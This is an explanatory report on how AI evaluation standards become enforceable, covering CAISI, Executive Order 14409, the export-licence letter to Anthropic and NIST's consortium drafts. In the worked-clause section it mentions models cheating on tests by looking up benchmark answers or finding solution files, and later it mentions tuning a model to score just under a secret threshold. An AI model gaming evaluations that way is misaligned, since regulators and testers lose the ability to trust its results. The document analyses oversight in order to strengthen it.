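# Enforceable AI evaluation standards: public-private partnerships, voluntary safety institutes and binding rules

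## What an AI evaluation standard is and what makes it enforceable

An AI evaluation is an empirical test of an AI model or system. It can measure what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold when someone tries to bypass them. An evaluation standard is a written, agreed specification of what to test, how to test it, and how to judge or report the result. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) run evaluations before release, and government institutes and private testers run them too. Much of this testing is voluntary, so the developer picks the tests, decides who gets access, and chooses what to do about a bad result. An enforceable standard would take some of those decisions away from the developer.

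### Evaluations, benchmarks, standards, audits and laws

A team that gives a model 200 programs with security flaws and counts how many flaws it finds is running an evaluation. The 200 programs and their scoring rule make up a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can run on any model. A standard is a document that specifies which programs to use, how many attempts the model gets and how to report the count. In an audit, an outside examiner checks the team's records to see whether it followed the standard. A legislature can pass a law that requires developers to run the test and lets a regulator fine those who don't.

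Specialists disagree on some of these terms. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union use "evaluation" for a set of tasks presented to a model. They acknowledge that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole testing exercise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory measurement agency, defines the term more broadly. In its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), evaluation covers any documented finding, in numbers or words, on how far something meets set criteria. "Testing" is the narrower activity of measuring a characteristic by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, which is usually what a regulator will want if it intends to impose fines.

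Most technical standards start out voluntary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs European standard-setting, defines a standard as a technical specification from a recognised body, for repeated use, "with which compliance is not compulsory". Organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) run the process of writing and approving standards. In the United States, Circular A-119 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) lists five conditions for a "voluntary consensus standard". The process must be open to interested parties and balanced, so that no single interest dominates. It must give people notice and time to object, and a way to appeal. It must also end in consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

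OMB also tells agencies to prefer standards that state a required result over standards that dictate a design. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) illustrates the difference with a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, and the manufacturer may use any material that passes, while a design standard requires copper of a given gauge. An AI performance standard would likewise set a limit on what a model may do under test and let the developer decide how to meet it. This approach depends on the test measuring the right thing. In another example from Carnahan and Phelps, a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element cannot show that the pot is electrically safe. Similarly, a multiple-choice quiz about hacking cannot show whether a model can hack.

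Checking whether something meets a standard is called conformity assessment. NIST distinguishes four kinds of checker: the maker, the buyer, an independent third party and the government. A maker can declare conformity itself, or an independent body can issue a certificate, and an accreditation body can check that the certifier is competent. Carnahan and Phelps write that self-declaration generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, suitable penalties exist, or someone can take bad products off the market. The last condition is difficult for AI because a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

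Independent checking alone does not make a standard enforceable. Carnahan and Phelps describe two American schemes that rely on third parties. Outside certifiers check appliances for the ENERGY STAR energy-efficiency label, but manufacturers can legally stay out of the scheme. The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing of children's products and backs that requirement with civil and criminal penalties, import surveillance and recalls.

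### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A standard is enforceable when it forms part of a legal duty and a public authority or court can impose a consequence for breaking that duty. A voluntary standard usually becomes enforceable in one of three ways.

Voluntary evaluation criteria can become binding once policymakers cite them in a law or regulation, as Fort (2024) notes in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. US agencies routinely cite standards in their regulations, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells them to use consensus standards rather than write their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. However, ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, keep most of their documents behind a paywall, so people may have to pay to read what the law requires of them. OMB asks agencies to weigh that cost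 before they cite a standard.

A law can state a broad requirement and presume that anyone who follows a recognised standard has met it. The EU AI Act (2024) applies this "presumption of conformity" to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models in *Article 40*. Following the standard is optional, but under *Article 55*, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models who follow neither a European standard nor an approved code must show the European Commission another adequate way of complying.

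The remaining way to enforce a standard is through a contract. A government department, or any large customer, can refuse to buy a model unless the seller meets the standard, and can sue if the seller promised to meet it and did not. This requires no new legislation, but it binds only companies that want the sale, and only to the terms the buyer included in the contract.

Actionability, measurability and enforceability are separate properties of a standard, though policy documents often ask for them together. A standard is *actionable* if the people it addresses can tell from the text what to do, when to do it, and what decision depends on the result. It is *measurable* if two competent teams applying it to the same model would get comparable results, and those results determine whether the model meets the standard. It is *enforceable* if breaching it has a legal consequence.

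NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the agency's AI centre, CAISI, released as a draft for comment in January 2026, gives guidelines for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Engineers can act on the advice, and it should make measurements more comparable, but they face no penalty for ignoring it. A statute that fined any developer for releasing "an unreasonably dangerous model" would be enforceable in court but barely measurable, because developers would have no test for whether a model crosses the line before they release it. A monthly benchmark score that nobody has to respond to is measurable but not actionable.

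### Five questions and a worked clause

Five questions show how far any arrangement, voluntary or binding, has got:

1. Who has the duty?
2. What is measured?
3. By what method?
4. Who checks, and with what access to the model and the records?
5. What follows if the model fails, or if the developer refuses?

The sentence "Developers should test for dangerous cyber capability" could appear in almost any set of AI principles. Few people would object to it, largely because it doesn't commit anyone to anything. Answering the questions in order turns it into a clause a regulator could use. The wording and numbers in this example are invented.

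The first step is to change "should" to "must" and specify who must act and by when: "A developer must test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, before release and before each major update." A small company can then see that the rule doesn't cover it, and a regulator can see who has missed the deadline.

The clause for step two is *"The test must measure the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws in widely used server software, without human help."* The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls what a test measures the "measurement construct". It tells evaluators to define the construct precisely, state what it leaves out and measure its component skills separately. This clause does not cover writing fraudulent emails. Finding a flaw and exploiting it should get separate scores, since a model could be good at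 one and poor at the other.

Step three of the rule reads, *"The developer must follow version 3 of the published protocol and report the result with its margin of error. A model crosses the line if the top of that range reaches one task in ten."* Without a protocol, a developer could satisfy step two with an afternoon of half-hearted testing. The protocol fixes the tools, the number of attempts and the elicitation, which is the effort put into drawing out the model's full ability. The network's guidance recommends that testers tune their prompts on one set of tasks, take the reported score from another, and keep full logs of both. This guidance mainly covers simpler automated tests. A realistic hacking test runs the model as an agent that uses tools over many steps, and the network leaves the extra difficulties of testing agents to other documents.

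The "one in ten" is a political judgement about how much risk the public should bear, and someone accountable has to make it. Measurement can show only where a model stands. Because the standard uses the "top of that range", the developer does not get the benefit of the doubt when the result is uncertain.

Step four reads, *"A laboratory that the regulator has accredited, and that is independent of the developer, must repeat part of the test with the safeguards switched off, and may read all the logs."* This means somebody besides the developer knows the answer. The laboratory's access matters as much as its independence, because a laboratory that can use only the public version may end up measuring how often the model refuses, which is little evidence of what it could do if someone got past the refusals. The laboratory needs the logs because models sometimes cheat. The network lists cases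 such as looking up benchmark answers online or finding solution files left in the test environment, and neither would be visible from the score alone.

*Step five: "If a model crosses the line, the developer may not release it until the regulator approves its safeguards. A developer that skips the test or denies the laboratory access faces the same bar, and a fine."* This gives the developer a reason to take the other four steps seriously. The penalty for refusing the test has to be at least as severe as the penalty for failing it. Otherwise, a company that suspects its model will fail would be better off keeping the laboratory out.

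Step three is the most likely to become outdated. Fort reports that ISO and the IEC typically revise a standard every five years, though a committee can start sooner, and AI changes much faster. In its 2025 outline, NIST declined to be specific or technical, saying the field was developing too rapidly. The invented clause avoids this problem by naming a protocol that someone can update without a new statute. But whoever updates the protocol can then tighten or loosen the law without a vote in the legislature.

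### Who would write it

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) urged governments to start sustained "multi-stakeholder" processes for setting frontier safety standards, with AI developers piloting practices alongside academia and civil society. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers. The standards could later become legal requirements. The paper's options for compliance ranged from voluntary certification, to a supervisory authority with the power to fine, to licences for the riskiest models. It acknowledged that a robust, comprehensive set of evaluation methods did not yet exist, and warned that rushed rules could become fixed too early.

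Each partner has its own interests and contributes something the others lack. Only a government can compel a company to grant access or penalise it for refusing. Governments also want their own AI industries to do well, and they often have too few technical staff. Anderljung and colleagues warned that because of this shortage, a regulator may know much less than the companies it oversees and end up serving their interests.

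AI companies have the models, the computing power and the knowledge of how the models work. They benefit from rules that are cheap, predictable and close to what they already do, and an established firm may not mind if newcomers struggle to comply. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Richards (2025), in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, praised NIST's process as a route to "robust, voluntary standards grounded in industry expertise". No standard will work without that expertise, but the Chamber's support for keeping standards voluntary deserves scrutiny.

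Academics contribute methods and can criticise a test without putting a product at risk. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on how reliably AI agents perform. Academics also need access, funding and results they can publish, which routine compliance tests seldom produce. Civil society groups ask who is harmed and monitor the other three groups. The privacy organisation EPIC, for example, commented on the same NIST draft. These groups have their own causes to advance and usually have few people to send to years of technical meetings. The European Union requires its standards organisations to encourage consumer, environmental and social groups to take part, but only representatives of national standards bodies make the final decision to adopt standards that the Commission requests.

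The first bodies governments set up were more modest than the scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Britain announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month it hosted the first global summit on AI safety. The United States announced its own institute that month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government bodies that focus on safety evaluations and have no regulatory powers. It also reports a criticism that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. An institute of this kind can help write the protocol in step three and, if the developer agrees, do the checking in step four, but it has no power to impose step five.

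## The US AI Safety Institute and its successor, CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. The Commerce Department put the institute inside NIST, so it could sign agreements with willing companies but not regulate them. The institute has never had its own statute, although members of Congress have proposed one.

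In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies would give it access to major new models before and after public release, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but the institute operated under NIST's general powers and continued its work. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and directed it to focus on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

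CAISI renegotiated the two original agreements, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By late October it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (Alder, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

### What CAISI cannot do

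CAISI cannot require a developer to hand over a model. If a company never signs an agreement, or withdraws from one, the centre can test only what the public can buy or download. That is sometimes enough, as with the DeepSeek evaluation CAISI published in September 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets anyone download its models, so CAISI needed no permission to test them. With a closed model, the public version's refusals and filters interfere with testing.

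The rules on when CAISI may publish its findings are less clear. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing, so outsiders have no right under those agreements to see the results. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. A developer could plausibly argue that this covers test results for an unreleased model, which would give it grounds to resist publication of a bad result even without a veto in its agreement. CAISI has more freedom to publish results for models that are already on sale.

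CAISI also has no power to delay a release or fine anyone. If its testers found that a model could write working attack code for a power station, CAISI could not stop the developer from releasing it. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

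At least one company with a CAISI agreement has asked for stronger rules. On the day of Trump's June 2026 order on AI security, OpenAI published a strategy paper calling for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, independent audits and a binding national framework, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI already gives CAISI access, so mandatory testing would change less for it than for rivals that don't, which is a reason to read the proposal with some care, though not to reject it.

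### Budget, output and independence

Congress made up to $10 million available to CAISI for fiscal year 2026. According to ABC News, this is about an eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, a respectable number for such a small body, though the count does not measure how hard the testers pushed each model.

CAISI gets some of its capacity from companies. Since February 2025 it has had a research agreement with Scale AI, which builds testing infrastructure for government and business. In October 2026 Scale published the partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, which has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Even when a model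 recognised a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told Alder that this was the most surprising result. Models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although researchers would expect them to.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale worked with CAISI to build the test. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, and that Scale could build similar tests for any other field. Fenkell has a commercial interest in saying this, but the division of labour is sensible because it lets a small agency use a company's specialists without handing them the decision about what counts as too dangerous.

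CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November.

CAISI also stopped publishing its research. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop issuing public reports on leading models' capabilities. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing its research. DualChem was published during this period, but under Scale's name.

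Two former officials also told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously and described ongoing conversations, so the arrangement may be looser than it sounds. The White House did not answer specific questions about it. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

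Both could turn out to be right. CAISI has stopped publishing reports, so outside researchers have little to compare with their own findings. If it were still publishing, they could notice when something looked wrong, and the reporting line would worry people less.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave agencies other than CAISI most of the responsibility for testing frontier models' hacking ability. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the testing scheme.

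Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, led the group. The group also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

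The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. If the model would be covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

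The order's window of "up to 30" days closes when the first trusted partners get the model, and public release may come much later. The order also sets no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the limit. Press accounts often describe the 30 days instead as a window before public release. Breaking Defense (2026), for example, reports that the government and its partners get access for 30 days "prior to publication".

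Section 3 of the order ends with a provision that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. But Section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those laws against an AI company ten days later.

The order does not mention CAISI. NIST's director represents the Commerce Department, but only as one of several officials the lead agencies must consult. The order puts an intelligence agency, which has good reasons to keep secrets, in charge of the threshold and leaves the government's measurement experts in an advisory role.

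The scheme also covers only cyber capability, so it would not apply to a model that gave a novice excellent help with a nerve agent but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service says that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, and that the order relies on existing budgets.

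A developer can refuse to take part without breaking any rule. The order provides no procedure for stopping a release if the testers find something alarming during the 30 days. In that respect the government is in much the same position as CAISI was under its agreements, although the NSA has far more expertise in hacking.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the administration said it was talking to "many more" companies. It planned a staff-level meeting with industry for the next day.

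The order makes the benchmarking process classified, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and there has been no sign of a release since. In October, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a Federation of American Scientists policy paper by Mingyan Liu, still could not identify any public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

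The Next Web, a technology news site, argued in August that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a preview window together create a de facto gate, which companies "cannot publicly evaluate or challenge". This is a good argument if the threshold is meant to serve as a standard. Developers cannot plan around a limit they don't know, and outside laboratories cannot replicate a secret test. By the definitions in the first section, such a threshold is neither actionable nor measurable for anyone who hasn't seen it.

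In a related point, Liu notes that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. The NSA might be very good at this, but nobody outside the agency can tell, including a developer who thinks it has misjudged their model.

Secrecy also favours companies with existing ties to the government. The three laboratories that commented on the draft could learn how the government planned to run the process, and perhaps influence it, though there is no public evidence that they saw the classified threshold at that stage. But a company with cleared staff and regular contact with officials is better placed to learn the threshold than a start-up with neither. It can then schedule its testing, choose its partners and plan its launch, while the start-up may not discover that the scheme covers its model until quite late.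 The order lets any developer ask about a model under development, which reduces the start-up's disadvantage but does not remove it.

There are serious reasons to keep some of this secret. A realistic hacking test may contain attack methods or unpatched flaws that would help criminals and foreign intelligence services. It could also reveal which capabilities the NSA worries about most, and so what the agency knows how to do. Fenkell told Alder that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning they do well on familiar questions without having the wider ability. A developer that knew the exact limit could also tune a model to score just below it.

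These reasons justify hiding the test questions, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding everything else. Scale keeps DualChem's data away from models but has published the number of questions, the topics, how experts reviewed them and roughly how models scored. The NSA could likewise publish the kinds of skill it tests, the rules for tools and attempts, and a general description of the level that triggers a designation. The worry about tuning would remain, though testers could reduce it by changing the hidden tasks. The procedural framework, which covers confidentiality, access and the choice of partners, contains little that would obviously help a hacker.

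Liu proposes that outside research centres that are federally funded and can already handle classified work, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the testing, while government agencies keep the final decision. NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres do not depend on AI companies for money, which removes one conflict of interest. But they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they are less convincingly independent of the agency they would be checking. Still, a second team with access to the tests could catch ordinary technical errors without making anything public.

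### The export-licence letter to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary scheme, the government in effect shut down two of Anthropic's models with a letter from the Commerce Department. The evidence for this is solid, although the letter was not public at the time. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Reuters saw a copy, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent it.

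On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its more powerful Mythos model, with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release. Amazon then told officials about a way around the safeguards. On 12 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply.

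Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everybody.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only "minor" flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. No test result has been published, so outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

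The legal basis is also in dispute. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 over emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. These are hard to apply because people normally use the models over the internet, and nobody ships them anything. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive.

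Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick partly eased the restrictions in a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 remained for the time being. Lutnick wrote, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and he reserved the right to change the approved list "at any time". It was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns. By mid-July, S&P Global was describing the controls as temporary.

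The letter is almost the opposite of a CAISI evaluation on the five questions. It gave one company a clear duty, backed by criminal penalties. But it came with no published measure of what made the models too dangerous, and no test that Anthropic could pass to get them back online.

### Is the voluntary scheme mandatory in practice?

Before any of this happened, some lawyers already doubted that Trump's scheme was purely voluntary. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Ropes & Gray, calls the scheme "voluntary in form" and includes the phrase "mandatory implications" in its full title. If companies have to take part in practice, the pressure must come from outside the order, most likely from government purchasing and other legal powers.

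There is little evidence that the government uses purchasing to secure early access to models. On 5 June Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A developer that wants those sales has a reason to stay on good terms with the government. But the order does not make early access a condition of any contract, and the Congressional Research Service mentions no such condition in its account of the memorandum.

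Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist, according to the Reuters story in Dawn. The dispute shows how much pressure the government can apply as a customer, but it concerned how the military could use the models, not a failed or refused evaluation.

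Export controls are better evidence. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced that it had previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of trusted partners. Mayer Brown quotes the company calling this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Axios reported that OpenAI had been through government reviews that the company called unsustainable. These companies may have had their own reasons for caution about hacking, but they had also just seen the government force a competitor's best models offline, so a request from the same officials must have been hard to refuse.

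The claim is about half right. No law requires a developer to give the government 30 days with its model, but in practice an American company with a model that is very good at hacking would take a large risk by ignoring the government's wishes. It has to satisfy a group of officials, whose views may change after the release. If Reuters' source is correct, Anthropic did what the voluntary scheme would later ask of developers by letting the government test Fable 5, and it got approval. It still lost the model three days after launch. A company that learns from this might cooperate more closely, or it might conclude that passing the test gives very little protection.

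In a statement carried in the Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic supported the government having the power to block a model within a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step under existing law. Once officials have identified the technical features that concern them, the Commerce Department could publish an export control listing those features, so every developer would know what triggers it. This would be much closer to a standard than a letter to one company, although the doubts about remote access would still need to be resolved.

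The administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several large technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the signatories left open the possibility of turning it into law later. An auditor hired under the accord could see more of a company's internal practices than CAISI does, but participation is voluntary and the accord as reported has no penalty for a bad audit. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not yet explained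 how it would monitor compliance.

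## How NIST's consortium drafts standards with industry, academia and civil society

CAISI tests models under private agreements with a handful of companies. NIST also runs a much larger and more open group that works on how to test AI in general. NIST (2023) called for members the day after the government announced the AI Safety Institute. The group launched in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 organisations, and later grew to more than 280. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and invited more organisations to join.

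The consortium's members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with nonprofits and state and local governments, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives* has statements from early members, including the model-testing group METR, the audit firm BABL AI, Carnegie Mellon University, the oil company BP and a children's mental health company.

### Who joins and who decides

Only organisations can join NIST's consortium, including foreign ones. Each must have expertise, products, data or models to contribute. It must also pass NIST's vetting and sign a cooperative research and development agreement, the usual contract for joint work with a federal laboratory. Under this agreement NIST can contribute staff and equipment but not money, so even a small charity must pay for its own experts' time. NIST selects members first come, first served, which does nothing to balance industry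 against other groups.

The 2026 version of the agreement restricts what members can say about the consortium. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, they may describe it publicly only by using one approved paragraph, although they can reshare NIST's own posts. A member that wants to publish an op-ed sends the draft to NIST for clearance. Members can presumably still criticise AI companies and AI policy. But a civil rights organisation that thought a task group was going wrong would have trouble saying so publicly, and public complaint is one of its few forms of leverage.

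The consortium works through six task groups. Two help write the draft standards described below, one on testing AI and one on documenting it. A third looks for gaps in evaluation methods, and a fourth develops tools for NIST's programme on assessing the risks and impacts of AI. The fifth works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, on problems such as faulty reasoning and leaks of sensitive information. NIST is restarting the sixth, on chemical and biological security. The agency expected activity to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, so the consortium had probably been fairly quiet before then.

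The consortium now also aims to promote AI adoption, including the use of American systems at home and abroad. This aim is in tension with writing tests that some of those systems might fail.

NIST chooses the topics, writes the drafts and decides which suggestions to accept, without a vote by members. It calls the results "NIST proposals". The consortium is only one source of advice. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the NIST official who leads the work, lists three others: emailed comments, listening sessions run by outside groups and a working group on AI standards. An organisation can use these to influence a draft without joining the consortium or accepting its limits on what members say.

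### The route of a zero draft

NIST started its "zero drafts" project in March 2025 in response to complaints that AI standards took too long to write and that too few kinds of people helped write them. A zero draft is a full proposal that NIST prepares with public input before a standards body starts work. NIST hopes that starting from a draft will help the body reach consensus faster.

One of the first two drafts covers AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification means checking whether developers built a system to its specification, and validation means checking whether the system suits its intended use. NIST published an outline in July 2025 and took comments on it until 12 September for use in the first full text. That text had not appeared when NIST updated the project page on 30 July 2026.

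After at least one more round of comments, NIST will submit the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and the IEC. INCITS/AI has to propose the draft as a new project, and the subcommittee has to accept it. National bodies then negotiate the text and vote on it, with one vote per country, before ISO and the IEC publish it. NIST's *Outline* (2025) says the agency expects to have no more influence at this stage than any typical contributor to a national body. Civil society groups may have to argue again for whatever they won in the zero draft, in a committee where, as in Europe, companies can more easily afford to send people.

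The whole process will probably take more than five years. The other zero draft, on documenting models and datasets, took about ten months to get from outline to public draft, and the testing draft has already taken longer. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, so if the testing draft appears in early 2027 and NIST hands it over at the end of that year, the standard would be published in late 2030. A quick committee might finish in 2029, but the subcommittee could also reject the project. Legislatures and regulators would not have a finished international standard to cite until publication.

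### What the outline would let anyone check

The document will serve as a framework for choosing tests and will not dictate methods.

| Part of the outline | What it covers | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Terms, concepts and processes for all sectors and types of AI | Nothing about a particular model |
| Definitions and concepts | What separates testing from other evaluation, and when each is suitable | Whether a report uses the terms correctly |
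| Documentation | What evaluators could not measure, how uncertain the results are, why they chose their methods | Whether the report contains this information |
| Governance and process | Setting objectives, consulting interested parties, giving assessors resources and independence | Whether the organisation's records show that it did so |
| Appendices | Worked examples and an incomplete catalogue of methods | Nothing, because these are illustrations |

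None of these provisions prescribes a measurable test. The definition of "testing" comes closest, with NIST's example of a system scored on how many inputs from a specified dataset it answers in the accepted way. But NIST does not set the dataset, the number of attempts or the minimum score.

The documentation provisions would be the easiest to enforce. If a law adopted them, a regulator could penalise a company that failed to state how uncertain its results were. The governance provisions could also support an audit, as process standards do in other industries. A company could comply fully with both and still release a dangerous model, because the standard would govern how it ran and reported its tests but let it decide which results were acceptable.

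NIST has respectable reasons for stopping there, besides the speed of change in the field. Formal proof of how a large model will behave is seldom possible, and test results often show tendencies rather than definite measurements. NIST adds that testing may never fully settle some much-debated questions about ethical behaviour. A shared vocabulary would also help, because specialists use the word "evaluation" in very different ways. The drawback of stopping there is that two developers could both follow the standard and run tests too different for anyone to compare their models.

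The documentation draft leaves similar freedom. In its *Extended Outline* (2025), NIST asked reviewers which parts of its templates should be required, recommended or merely suggested. By July 2026, it was describing the draft as listing fields that "should or could" appear, and neither word creates a requirement in standards drafting.

### What industry and civil society asked for

The US Chamber of Commerce wants standards to stay voluntary, but the changes it requested to the testing outline would make the text more demanding. Richards asked NIST to move adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, from an appendix into the core of the document. He also asked for monitoring after release, a common scale for the severity of problems, guidance on AI agents, and requirements for checking where a model and its components came from.

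TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, sent a longer letter on the same day. It contains all eight of the Chamber's recommendations and some of the same examples, so the two letters probably should not count as independent opinions. TechNet added the most useful idea in either letter, a library of mathematically defined metrics for each kind of risk. It argued that telling developers to make a model "robust" or "fair" is not enough without a way to quantify these qualities. However, organisations would select their own metrics from the library, so a company could pick the ones that made its model look good.

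The largest developers work together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum asked for separate guidance on general-purpose models, drawing on practices described in the Forum's own reports. It pointed out that testers know what to check in a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, because the program's inputs and outputs are narrow. But nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. The Forum also wanted NIST to say whether the standard would cover conformity assessment, which matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to enforce it.

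The Forum also wants testers to consider "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. This is sensible when a model only repeats a textbook, but it becomes a problem if the comparison includes rival AI models. Each release then raises the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can add up to a large danger without any one developer failing the test.

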